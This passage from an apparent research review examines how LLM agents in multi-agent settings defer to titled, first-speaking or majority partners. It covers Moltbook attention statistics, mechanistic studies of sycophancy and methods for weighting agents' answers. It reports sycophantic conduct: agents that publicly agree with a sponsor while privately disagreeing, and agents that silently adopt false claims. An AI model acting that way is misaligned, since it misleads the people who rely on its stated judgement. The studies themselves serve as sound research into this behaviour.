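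Position on the canvas could explain this. If nine agents form a three-by-three square, the middle one has eight neighbours and a corner one has three. Agents that copied a random neighbour would copy the middle agent about four times as often as a corner one. Auber acknowledges that the experiments did not control for position.

The third phase replaced the word limit with a measure of how surprising the collective picture was, and the agents worked together to increase it. In the fourth, another copy of the same model also scored how well each agent predicted the effect of its actions. Every agent saw the resulting ranking and could follow the best predictors. Some agents then led while others imitated them, and the leaders changed when a new pattern took over the canvas.

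The set-up therefore supplied a ranking, along with a reason and a way to follow it. It left open only who would lead, and the leaders kept changing. Auber calls the result a "proto-hierarchy" but acknowledges that the sessions were too few, short and small to prove anything, and that the visible scores may have amplified the effect or even caused it. The order of the prompts and the model's judgement of its own copies may also have contributed. Auber has not yet assessed how a Gini-type measure of attention changes over a longer run.

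Auber thinks the unequal copying in the second phase suggests that the hierarchy began before any ranking was visible. But the agents in that phase were told to copy, so their copying does not show that they would copy without the instruction. Auber's proposed next test, which hides the scores, would be more informative if it also removed the instruction to copy and moved the agents around the canvas.

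### Networks that agents build themselves

Agents may also gain a central position by choosing their own contacts. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, ran experiments with 100 agents of two types, which differed in underlying model, model size or system prompt. Each network began with four unconnected agents, and others joined over time. One agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decided how strong the link should be.

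One type of agent often became more central than the other, and in some cases the more central type was the weaker model. However, an administrator program selected the agents' candidates, and a type's chance of selection depended on how prominent it already was. An early lead could therefore grow partly because of the sampling rule. The program chose agents at random within each type, so the experiment compares the positions of the two types and does not rank individuals.

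Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, in their mathematical model, the prominence of each type converges to a single stable level. This implies that two identical types of equal size would end up equally prominent, since otherwise swapping them would give a second stable outcome. The model therefore explains how differences between agents lead to differences in position, but not how identical agents become unequal.

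#### Free-running agents

*OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that post without a fixed task on Discord, a group chat platform. In a graph of their mentions and replies, one agent was addressed most, another addressed others most, and a third was on the edge. The graph shows who received attention, but not whether the most-addressed agent changed the others' minds. In a group of six, some agent will almost always receive the most messages. The researchers also changed the agents' set-up during the run and could not separate the effect of this change from behaviour that arose by itself.

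Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, is much larger. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analysed its first 12 days, with 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts. The Gini index was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes, and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Other measures were less extreme. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a Gini index of 0.839 for activity, and in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

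Attention on this scale is far more unequal than chance would make it, but it is hard to know who gave it. One post received 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that posted or commented in the data. Voters' identities are not public, and a security flaw suggested that the platform could do little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. People may also have told their agents what to post.

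The first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter, and the medians were 21 and 1. Preferential attachment would produce this gap, but Price and colleagues point out that early accounts also had less competition and more days to collect votes. Early accounts may also have had more skilled operators. Comparing the votes each post received in its first 24 hours would remove the advantage of extra time.

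Only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. One account, Senator_Tommy, received comments from 288 agents and commented on the posts of 12. This one-sided attention is not clear evidence of a hierarchy, since a comment can be an objection or an advertisement as easily as a sign of respect. The data also cannot show whether any ranking was consistent across pairs, because about 99.9% of possible pairs had no recorded contact.

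The evidence suggests that rankings don't last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calculated each agent's daily PageRank on Moltbook, a score that rises when an agent receives attention, especially from agents that receive a lot of it themselves. Some agents scored far above the rest on a given day, but the agents at the top kept changing. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory.

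A simpler explanation is that most accounts did not stay long enough to hold a rank. In Price's data, 46% of accounts posted or commented only once, and the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was about two and a half minutes. Repeating the PageRank analysis with only the accounts active every day would show whether agents that keep meeting one another develop a more stable order.

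## Why does a model yield to a higher-ranked partner?

No single explanation fits all the results. Pretrained models already adopt other speakers' wrong answers, so training models to be agreeable cannot be the whole cause, although later training may strengthen their deference to authorities. Models give more weight to a partner's track record than to its title, as a sensible agent would, but cues unrelated to accuracy also sway them. Pressure to please a partner mostly changes what models say openly, while a repeated factual claim often changes their private answers too.

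### Four explanations and what they predict

A model may yield to a higher-ranked partner because it is imitating people. Its training text contains many scenes in which juniors accept what doctors, judges and managers tell them, so it is likely to continue a similar scene the same way. It may also be obeying a prompt that states whose judgement counts. Preference training may have made it sycophantic, as researchers call it, by rewarding answers that people liked, since people often like to hear that they are right. Or the model may be reasonably treating rank as evidence, since a consultant is more likely than a student to be right about a diagnosis.

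| Explanation | Model before fine-tuning | Title unrelated to accuracy | Answer given in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Already yields | Matters if it matters in human text | Could go either way |
| Obedience | Yields little, because it follows instructions poorly | Matters only if the prompt says so | Usually the same as in public |
| Agreeableness | Yields much less than after training | Matters if its holder seems to want agreement | Often returns to the original view |
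| Sensible updating | Could already yield | Changes nothing | The same as in public |

These explanations can all be partly true, and some are hard to tell apart. For example, if people mostly defer to those who know more, a model that imitates them will seem to defer for good reason.

### How much should an agent move?

Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. One agent is right 70% of the time and its partner 90%. Only the partner is right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and only the agent is right in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so they disagree 34% of the time. When they disagree, the partner is right about 79% of the time (0.27/0.34). If the agent has no other information, it should switch to its partner's answer whenever they disagree.

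If two models are each right 70% of the time and disagree on a question with two possible answers, the partner has a 50% chance of being right, so switching gains nothing. A title that carries no information about accuracy doesn't change that chance, so it shouldn't affect the model's answer.

For an agent with accuracy *a* and a partner with accuracy *b*, the general rule is:

odds that the partner is right = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] ÷ [*a*/(1 − *a*)]

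In the first example, this is 9 ÷ 2.33, or about 3.9 to 1. The rule also works for comparing two answers to a multiple-choice question if each agent's wrong answers are spread evenly over the options.

Whether an agent should yield depends on how likely each agent is to be right on the question at hand. An agent that is 95% sure of an answer should keep it when a partner that is right 90% of the time disagrees, because the partner then has only a 32% chance of being right. It is therefore sensible for models to yield more when they are unsure, as they did in Guo and colleagues' study.

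Several partners can outweigh one agent even if none of them is more accurate than the agent. If the agent and three partners are each right 70% of the time and all three partners oppose it, the odds are 5.4 to 1 in the partners' favour. This assumes that their errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the three partners always agreed with one another, they would count as one and the odds would be even.

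Batra and colleagues measured how quickly discussion removes this independence. If ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they are right, three agents correct errors as well as 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone for as many rounds. An agent late in a debate should therefore give two agreeing partners little more weight than one.

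### Do models respond to evidence of accuracy?

The best support for sensible updating is Batra's finding that a peer's track record sways models more than a professorship does. If a "strong" record meant being right 80% of the time and a "poor" one 50%, the rule above would multiply the odds of the peer's answer by 4. The measured factors were 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Under that assumption, Qwen and Llama would be responding too little and Gemma too much. But the prompts gave no percentages, so only the direction of the effect can be checked.

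The models register status even though they ignore it. A simple reading of Qwen's internal activity ranked a professor above an ordinary person in 85% of pairs. Batra and colleagues then copied the internal difference between the two titles, or between the two records, from one run of the model into another. Even after they scaled both differences to the same size, the record had 3.7 times the effect of the title in Qwen, about 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma.

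Sensible updating can't fully explain other results. In the same study, all the agents in a debate were copies of one model, so a response's author was no guide to its quality. Yet relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own previous one, without changing a word of it, multiplied the odds that the agent would give the same answer by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the response to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. The arbitrary colour groups in Soffer and colleagues' experiments carried no information either, but models followed a wrong majority about four times as often when it shared their colour.

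The position of an authority's claim can also affect how often a model defers. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording. All five models then deferred more often, though one did so by only 2.6 percentage points.

#### Experts compared with a bare assertion

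In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) also test what an expert label adds. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently on its own, along with arguments that three other models had written for a wrong answer. A model processes text in a series of layers, each revising an internal state. Kumarappan and Mujoo count the model as yielding if its state at layer 25 of 32 is closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the one for the right answer, so their rates measure its internal state rather than its printed answers.

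With the arguments presented as three anonymous perspectives, the model yielded on 35.8% of questions. The researchers then added a closing line:

| Closing line | Yielded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Another AI model gave this answer | 40.3% |
| 100 out of 100 sources give this answer | 64.8% |
| This is the correct answer | 69.8% |
| Experts agree on this answer | 71.8% |
| 3 out of 3 sources give this answer | 82.3% |

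The line about experts was only 2 points more effective than the bare assertion, well within the margin of error. This agrees with Hu and Qu's finding that most of the effect occurs without a speaker. It also means that a study comparing "experts agree" with no closing line would have attributed 36 points to expertise. The line about 3 sources probably did best because it matched the prompt, which contained exactly three perspectives.

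### Is the tendency there before fine-tuning?

If pretrained models already yield, preference training cannot have created the tendency. The study of job titles compared training stages but could not test this, because all its models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested pretrained models. The table shows how often each model yielded when three named models gave the wrong answer, and how often it yielded when the same messages appeared as its own earlier turns.

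| Model family | Named peers, pretrained | Named peers, fine-tuned | Own earlier turns, pretrained | Own earlier turns, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 75.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 87.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 15.2% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 43.2% |

Each figure covers only the questions that model answered confidently alone. When the researchers used only questions that both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model answered confidently alone, the pretrained version yielded at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral. They conclude that fine-tuning partly reduces the problem rather than causing it. That is true of these models on average, but the effect clearly depends on the model family.

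The pretrained models may have been completing text rather than responding socially. Their prompt repeated one letter several times, then ended with the start of a sentence that would give the correct answer. Repeating that letter is a reasonable way to finish the sentence, whether or not the model represents the speakers as people or colleagues. The result therefore supports imitation mainly in the narrow sense of continuing a pattern.

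These peers also had no rank. *Token-Level Diagnosis* tested an authority's wrong claim and found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect. With one authority and the claim placed after the question, the pretrained Llama 3.0 deferred 36% of the time and the fine-tuned version 76%. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 60% and 85%. Fine-tuning may make a model more responsive to authorities in particular, or simply more likely to give whatever answer a prompt seems to call for. Nobody has tested peers and authorities with the same questions on both versions of a model to see whether the type of speaker explains the conflicting results.

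Despite these conflicting results, agreeableness cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate was already 36% or 60% before any fine-tuning. The increases of 40 and 25 points suggest that later training also contributes.

### Do models defer without an instruction?

In Barkett's study, credentials had little clear effect until the prompts said whose judgement took precedence, so obedience to the prompt probably explains much of that result. Instructions can also reduce yielding. When Kumarappan and Mujoo told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, its rate of yielding to three named peers fell from 75.8% to 10.8%. When the prompt simply asserted the wrong answer and mentioned no peers, the same instruction lowered the rate only from 64.0% to 50.3%. Llama apparently applied the instruction much more to the kind of claim it named than to others.

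Models also rank experts when nobody tells them to. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested three models on questions from US medical licensing exams. After the answer options, a hint reported the answer given by a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. All four gave the same wrong answer, and the prompt did not say how much weight to give the hint.

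Accuracy fell further with each step up in the hint-giver's rank. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers say they tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly alone, yet they report accuracy without a hint as roughly 60% when it should have been 100%.

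The ordering is good evidence that obedience is not the complete explanation. It does not distinguish imitation from sensible updating, because in medicine these ranks are informative about accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, a physician 80% and a first-year student 40%. When the model disagrees with one of them, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of the physician but more than 2 to 1 against the student, so a sensible agent with no further information would follow the physician and ignore the student. Joswin and colleagues treat the physician's influence as a bias because the hint was always wrong, but the models could not have known that.

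A physician's hint on a question about medieval history would be more informative than one on a medical question. A model that imitates human deference might give the physician's hint more weight than a student's even on history, since status carries over to unrelated subjects in human groups. A model that updates sensibly on its partner's likely knowledge would do so only if physicians know more history than students.

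### What happens inside the model?

#### The answer often changes before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen went on to change its answer, its forced answer often already matched the new one, and much more often after reading peers than when reconsidering alone. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern. Llama's forced answer matched the new one in 52.4% of changes made after reading peers and 35.4% of those made alone, and Gemma's rates were 48.5% and 12.6%. Agents that kept their original answer gave it at this point 97% to 99% of the time, so the method does not generally disturb answers.

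In two controls with Qwen, neutral filler of the same length as the agent's reasoning left the gap between debate and solitary reconsideration intact, while reasoning written for a different question reduced it from 43 points to 4.6. Most of that reduction came from the solitary condition, where the rate of matching rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. In debate, it fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%, so the second control is weak evidence that unrelated reasoning undoes a peer's influence.

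An agent that changes its answer early may still have considered the argument it read. Batra and colleagues found that showing Qwen only its peers' answers multiplied the odds of its adopting one by 1.8, while showing only their reasoning, with the final-answer line removed, multiplied the odds by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. But reasoning usually reveals its conclusion, so these shares probably overstate what the argument contributed beyond the answer.

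An agent that quickly changes its position after reading a good argument could be updating sensibly or imitating its partner. The experiment mainly shows that an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it yielded.

#### Where the wrong answer takes over

Joswin and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. With the physician's hint, the hinted answer stayed more probable than the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. They call these late layers, but layer 17 is about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

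Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that the wrong answer took over at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, though their model was responding to three peers rather than a physician. Replacing the model's internal state with its state from a run without peers had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but at layer 18 or later it restored 96.8% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. Peers and authorities may therefore influence this model through a similar mechanism, which would suggest that rank strengthens a general response to other people's answers. Larger models may work differently, as *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found no sudden override in Llama-3.1-70B, where the difference between sycophantic and other responses grew steadily up to the last layer.

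Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from Gemma's internal state when it had no hint, then applied the classifier to its internal state when it had the physician's hint. On questions where Gemma changed its answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected by chance.

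This probably shows only that the model was about to print a different letter. Ni and Zou had a coordinator order agents to report a given letter regardless of what they thought the answer was. In a similar reading of the internal state, the agent's own letter never ranked first in 1,000 cases, even though the agents were only following orders. One of Joswin's examples also suggests that the model retains the knowledge. Gemma correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

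#### The premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou therefore looked for the unstated step behind the answer, such as Spain in their question about the Sagrada Família. For each agent that gave in to three peers, they checked whether a word for its original premise was among the 100 words its internal state most favoured, then subtracted the same measure for an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means the original premise left no more trace than the unrelated one. They repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden.

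| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All four models represented the original premise when their first answer was hidden, so they must have worked it out again from the question. The premise could still affect the answer in the two Qwen models. Artificially strengthening it made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, while strengthening an unrelated premise did so in 8% and 9%. Strengthening the original premise had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

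Ni and Zou do not treat a represented premise as a belief. A represented premise also does not show that the agent merely complied, because a sensible agent would also work out its own answer before concluding that three peers were more likely to be right. Nor is a missing premise good evidence of persuasion. When a coordinator dictated the answer, three of the models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

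### Do models yield only in public?

Social psychologists distinguish compliance, which is agreeing in public without changing one's view, from acceptance, which is actually changing one's view. Researchers can look for the difference by asking an agent the same question in private.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found that agents often complied when they had a reason to please their partner, but rarely did when the prompt assigned only job roles. Extra social detail alone did not produce compliance: when the prompt added background that supported the agent's own position, its public and confidential positions differed in only 0.5% of turns. In one case, an agent publicly backed a promotion to honour its sponsor's influence, then wrote in confidence that the evidence for it "remains insufficient". Sensible updating cannot explain this, since a sponsor's past help is not evidence that a candidate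 deserves promotion. Agreeableness or imitation of office politics could explain it.

When agents were given only job roles, their public and private answers matched closely. This may mean that agents that yielded to a senior partner in public also yielded in private, but the answers would also match if an agent held out in both.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the reverse of compliance, in which agents can come to believe a false answer without saying so to their peers. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, with zero, one or three of them repeatedly asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every other agent for its answer in a separate call hidden from its peers. Across six models, 0.6% of these agents privately gave the false answer at the end when nobody promoted it, compared with 44.8% when one agent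 did and 60.5% when three did.

With three such agents, the others gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When their private answer was false, their public message usually ignored the claim or hedged. Agents were free not to state an answer in the chat, but that does not explain the gap, because those whose private answer was true openly rejected the claim in 61.9% of their turns, while those whose private answer was false endorsed it in only 34.3%. The private question asked agents to draw on the discussion, so they might have been reporting what the group thought. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agent's own answer, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, and hiding which earlier messages were their own made no difference.

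A model may privately accept a claim without good reason. An agent that keeps repeating a claim adds little evidence after the first time, and its nine peers had almost never given the false answer before the discussion. Models with equal knowledge also differed greatly in how often they adopted false answers. HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers in one set of questions, but after a discussion with three agents giving the false answer, HY3 gave that answer to 25% of the questions it had known and GPT-OSS-120B to 80%.

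The two studies probably got different results because they applied different kinds of pressure. Ghaffarizadeh's agents had something to gain from agreeing about a decision, while Huang's heard a factual claim from partners that could neither reward nor punish them. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, and its public and confidential positions differed in only 12% to 13% of turns even when it had something to gain from agreeing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions nearly always differed, so the result depends on the model as well as the situation.

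A higher-ranked partner can apply two kinds of pressure, because it may know more and may control a promotion. If the title only suggests knowledge, models probably change their confidential answers as well as their open ones. Choi and colleagues' agents, for instance, moved toward titled partners in scores that those partners never saw, though they did much the same with untitled partners. If the partner also has power over them, many models are likely to agree openly but keep their own view in their confidential answers.

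## Does influence go to the agents that know most?

Influence goes only partly to the agents that know most. When a strong model disagrees with two weaker ones, its answer usually prevails, but it loses much of that influence if it speaks last. Teams also tend to compromise with their expert when they would do better to follow it. A status hierarchy helps a group if the most influential agents are also the most likely to be right, but does harm if influence goes to whoever has a title, speaks first or sounds sure.

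### One strong agent and two weaker ones

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. The two weaker agents are each right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the group is right.

| Whose answer prevails | Strong agent right 90% of the time | Strong agent right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The strong agent's | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| A weaker agent's, because of its title | 70.0% | 70.0% |
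| The majority's | 86.8% | 82.6% |

Giving the title to the wrong agent lowers the group's accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Majority voting does worse than the 90% agent alone because that agent is still more likely to be right when both of the others oppose it. The group does better by outvoting the 80% agent, which is more likely to be wrong when both of the others oppose it.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best way to combine independent answers is to give each agent this weight and choose the answer with the largest total:

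weight = ln[(*K* − 1) × *x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]

Here *x* is the agent's accuracy and *K* is the number of options. With two options, a 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and two 70% agents have a combined weight of 1.69, so the group should always follow the strong agent. This holds as long as the strong agent's accuracy is above 84.5%. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 3.89, so the group should follow the weaker agents when they agree, because two agents seldom make the same mistake by chance. A group that does this is right 92.2% of the time. The ideal amount of deference therefore depends on the task as well as on the agents.

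### Do teams follow their best member?

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent had expert information about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's on the Moon task and 56% higher on the yacht task. Teams that were told which agent was the expert did no better, with errors 82% and 59% higher than the expert's.

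Teams may fall short of their expert because the other agents compromise with it instead of deferring to it. In one transcript, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the Moon's sunlit side in heated suits, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert (r = 0.55), and teams that deferred more came closer to it (r = −0.44). These are only correlations, and compromise is easier in a ranking than on a multiple-choice question because agents can settle on a position in between.

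The researchers also gave teams of different models 100 questions from each of five standard tests and named an expert for each question, usually a model that had answered it correctly on its own.

| Test | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
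| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% compares the first column of figures with the last, a standard that no single model meets. Uninformed teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four tests, a gap that could be chance with so few questions, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Informed teams beat the best single model on four tests.

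The researchers conclude that teams can identify their expert but fail to use its knowledge. The ranking tasks support this better than the tests do. On three of the five tests, telling teams who the expert was recovered more than half of the shortfall from the last column, so not knowing whom to follow was the larger problem there. No working system could provide this hint, because it depends on knowing who got each question right.

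Other mixed teams have done worse than their best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of other models' answers, the best debate between different models reached 84.5% accuracy, while its strongest member reached 87.8% alone. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

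A competent agent can persuade the others only if they can recognise a good argument. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents sometimes began in a majority that was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases, compared with only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Weaker agents may therefore struggle most to use an expert's help, even though they need it most. However, Soffer and colleagues found that models conform most on the kinds of question that other models find hardest, where yielding makes most sense.

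### Speaking first and sounding sure

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested debates between one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model, using ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, then the majority's answer became the team's. To measure influence, the researchers counted how often the team ended with each side's answer on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone. They left out debates that ended with a third answer.

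| Order | Strong agent's answer prevailed | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong agent last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

The strong agent prevailed more often than not in both orders, although it was outnumbered, so influence follows competence to some extent. But moving the strong agent from first to last lowered its success rate by 21 points, a large effect for a change unrelated to what it knows.

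Xu and colleagues call this first-speaker bias, but they compared only the first and last positions. A strong agent that speaks last has read two messages from copies of the same model. Those messages probably agree, so part of the effect may be majority pressure. Order also matters less in other settings. In the scheduling negotiations of *CalBench* (2026), the first speaker did no better than the others, with average excess costs of 1.84 and 1.86. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found only small effects of order on accuracy.

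More influence for the strong agent did not always make the team more accurate. When it spoke last, a prompt telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence to 68.4% and the team's accuracy to 68.1%. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised its influence to 71.4%, but accuracy was lower, at 67.2%. Xu and colleagues infer that the weaker agents contribute something useful, and point out that the team beat the strong model alone (62.3%) in either speaking order. That comparison favors the team, because the strong model gave only one answer when alone but had four turns in the debate. A control in which it reconsidered alone four times would show how much its partners added.

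Confidence is a poor basis for influence because confident agents are often wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the correlation between an agent's stated confidence and its correctness before any discussion was between 0.02 and 0.17. After debating a set of hard arithmetic problems, agents running on one model, Ministral, reported an average confidence of 98 out of 100 and were right 14% of the time. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, answers given with at least 0.9 confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers given with 0.6 to 0.7 confidence.

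It is less clear whether agents follow confident partners. The two models in *CRAwDAD* (2025) were more often persuaded by more confident arguments, but they may have been responding to the quality of the arguments rather than the stated confidence. In the logic puzzles, letting agents see one another's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents both to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence reports they receive.

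### Removing the names

Another approach is to hide who gave each answer. Choi and colleagues, who devised the Conformity and Obstinacy measures, tested this on five models and four sets of questions. Their standard prompt shows an agent its own answer, labelled "your most recent opinion", followed by the opinions of other agents. The anonymised prompt lists the same responses in random order and labels them all as opinions from agents, so it no longer identifies which one is the agent's own.

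With the usual labels, agents gave their partner's answer extra weight in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and favoured their own in the other two, both with Mistral 7B. Conformity and Obstinacy should be about equal for identical agents without such a bias. They were within 0.1 of each other in 5 of the 20 cases with labels and in 17 without them. Removing the labels sometimes reversed the bias. On medical questions, Llama 8B went from favouring its partner's answer by 0.151 to favouring its own by 0.157, even though it could not tell which answer was its own.

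On the medical questions, anonymity also made Qwen 32B agents abandon a right answer for a partner's wrong one 64.3% less often, but it made them abandon a wrong answer for a right one only 14.9% less often.

Anonymity hardly changed team accuracy. Choi and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy should not be expected to rise. If all the agents are equally likely to give each answer, a partner's answer is on average no better than the agent's own, so giving it more or less weight has no systematic effect. But the proof ignores the arguments that agents give for their answers. The results for Qwen 32B suggest that these arguments matter, since its agents were more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. The team's score still didn't improve, probably because the agents seldom disagreed or because the majority was already right when they did. *More Debate, Same Evidence* also found that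 anonymity changed accuracy by at most one or two points.

The experiment removed the labels for self and partner but did not test removing titles. The closest test gave agents personas. Anonymity reduced conformity to a doctor from 52.2% to 34.8% and to a general assistant from 64.3% to 42.9%, a fall of one third in each case. The researchers conclude that hiding identities does not specifically weaken deference to experts. The evidence is weak because the percentages are consistent with as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant. The standard prompt also doesn't mention a partner's persona, so agents may not have known they were reading a doctor's answer.

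Hiding a title that carries information can make a group less accurate. In the example above, a group that knows which agent is right 90% of the time can follow it, while an anonymous group can only follow the majority, which is right 86.8% of the time. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* includes a task in which each agent had private facts about one of four election candidates. Teams that didn't know who was informed about whom had an error 66% above the expert baseline. Telling them reduced the gap to 17%, a difference of about two standard errors. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful, and present anonymity as a way to control its influence.

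### Mixing different models

Anonymity does nothing about a mistake that all the agents share. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied how groups magnify a shared leaning, using a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Agents choose between two options, and *m* is their average choice, from −1 if all choose one option to +1 if all choose the other. In simplified form:

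next *m* = tanh(*c* × *m* + *b*)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. *c* grows with the agents' conformity and with how many peers each one sees, and shrinks as their output becomes more random. *b* is the agents' own leaning, also scaled down by randomness. If *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, a group that starts evenly divided settles at an *m* of about 0.2. With the same *b* and a *c* of 2, it settles at about 0.97, which is near-unanimity. The shift from weak to strong agreement happens around *c* = 1, and is gradual in small groups.

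Okawa tested groups of three agents on choices with no right answer, such as between two symbols, while varying how strongly the agents leaned towards one option. Groups running on a single model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) ended with an *m* between −0.7 and 0.5. Mixing the models narrowed the range to −0.5 to 0.2. The models differ in which way they lean and how strongly they react to their peers, so their responses partly cancel out.

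Neither symbol is correct, so this result concerns bias, not accuracy, and does not show that the most knowledgeable model gains influence. Okawa did find better performance and less bias on two realistic tasks, recommending investments and judging other models' answers. However, those groups mixed sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, rather than different models.

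Mixing models can also bring in weaker members, as in *SLMJury*. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels that mixed different judges were more accurate before the debate and benefited from deliberating.

### Separate answers and track records

A system can also collect every agent's answer before any of them sees another's. This prevents the first speaker from shaping the other initial answers and keeps the agents' errors more independent, but it protects the final answer only if the system uses the separate answers to produce it. The teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* gave individual opinions before their discussion and spoke in random order, yet still persuaded their experts to compromise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, forcing judges to reach consensus gave the lowest accuracy of four procedures, and combining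 their separate judgments after a debate worked better.

If agents never talk, they cannot learn from one another. In the election task, each agent knew something the others did not, and no vote among isolated agents could have combined those facts.

Weighting agents by past accuracy keeps information about expertise and makes titles unnecessary, but it requires known answers to enough earlier questions. Ai and colleagues avoid this requirement by estimating accuracy from how often models agree, and their methods consistently beat majority voting. An overall record also hides differences between subjects, so a model that is excellent at chemistry and poor at law may get too little weight in chemistry and too much in law. Because copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, *MiniRep* (2026) limits the total influence of agents that run on the same model.

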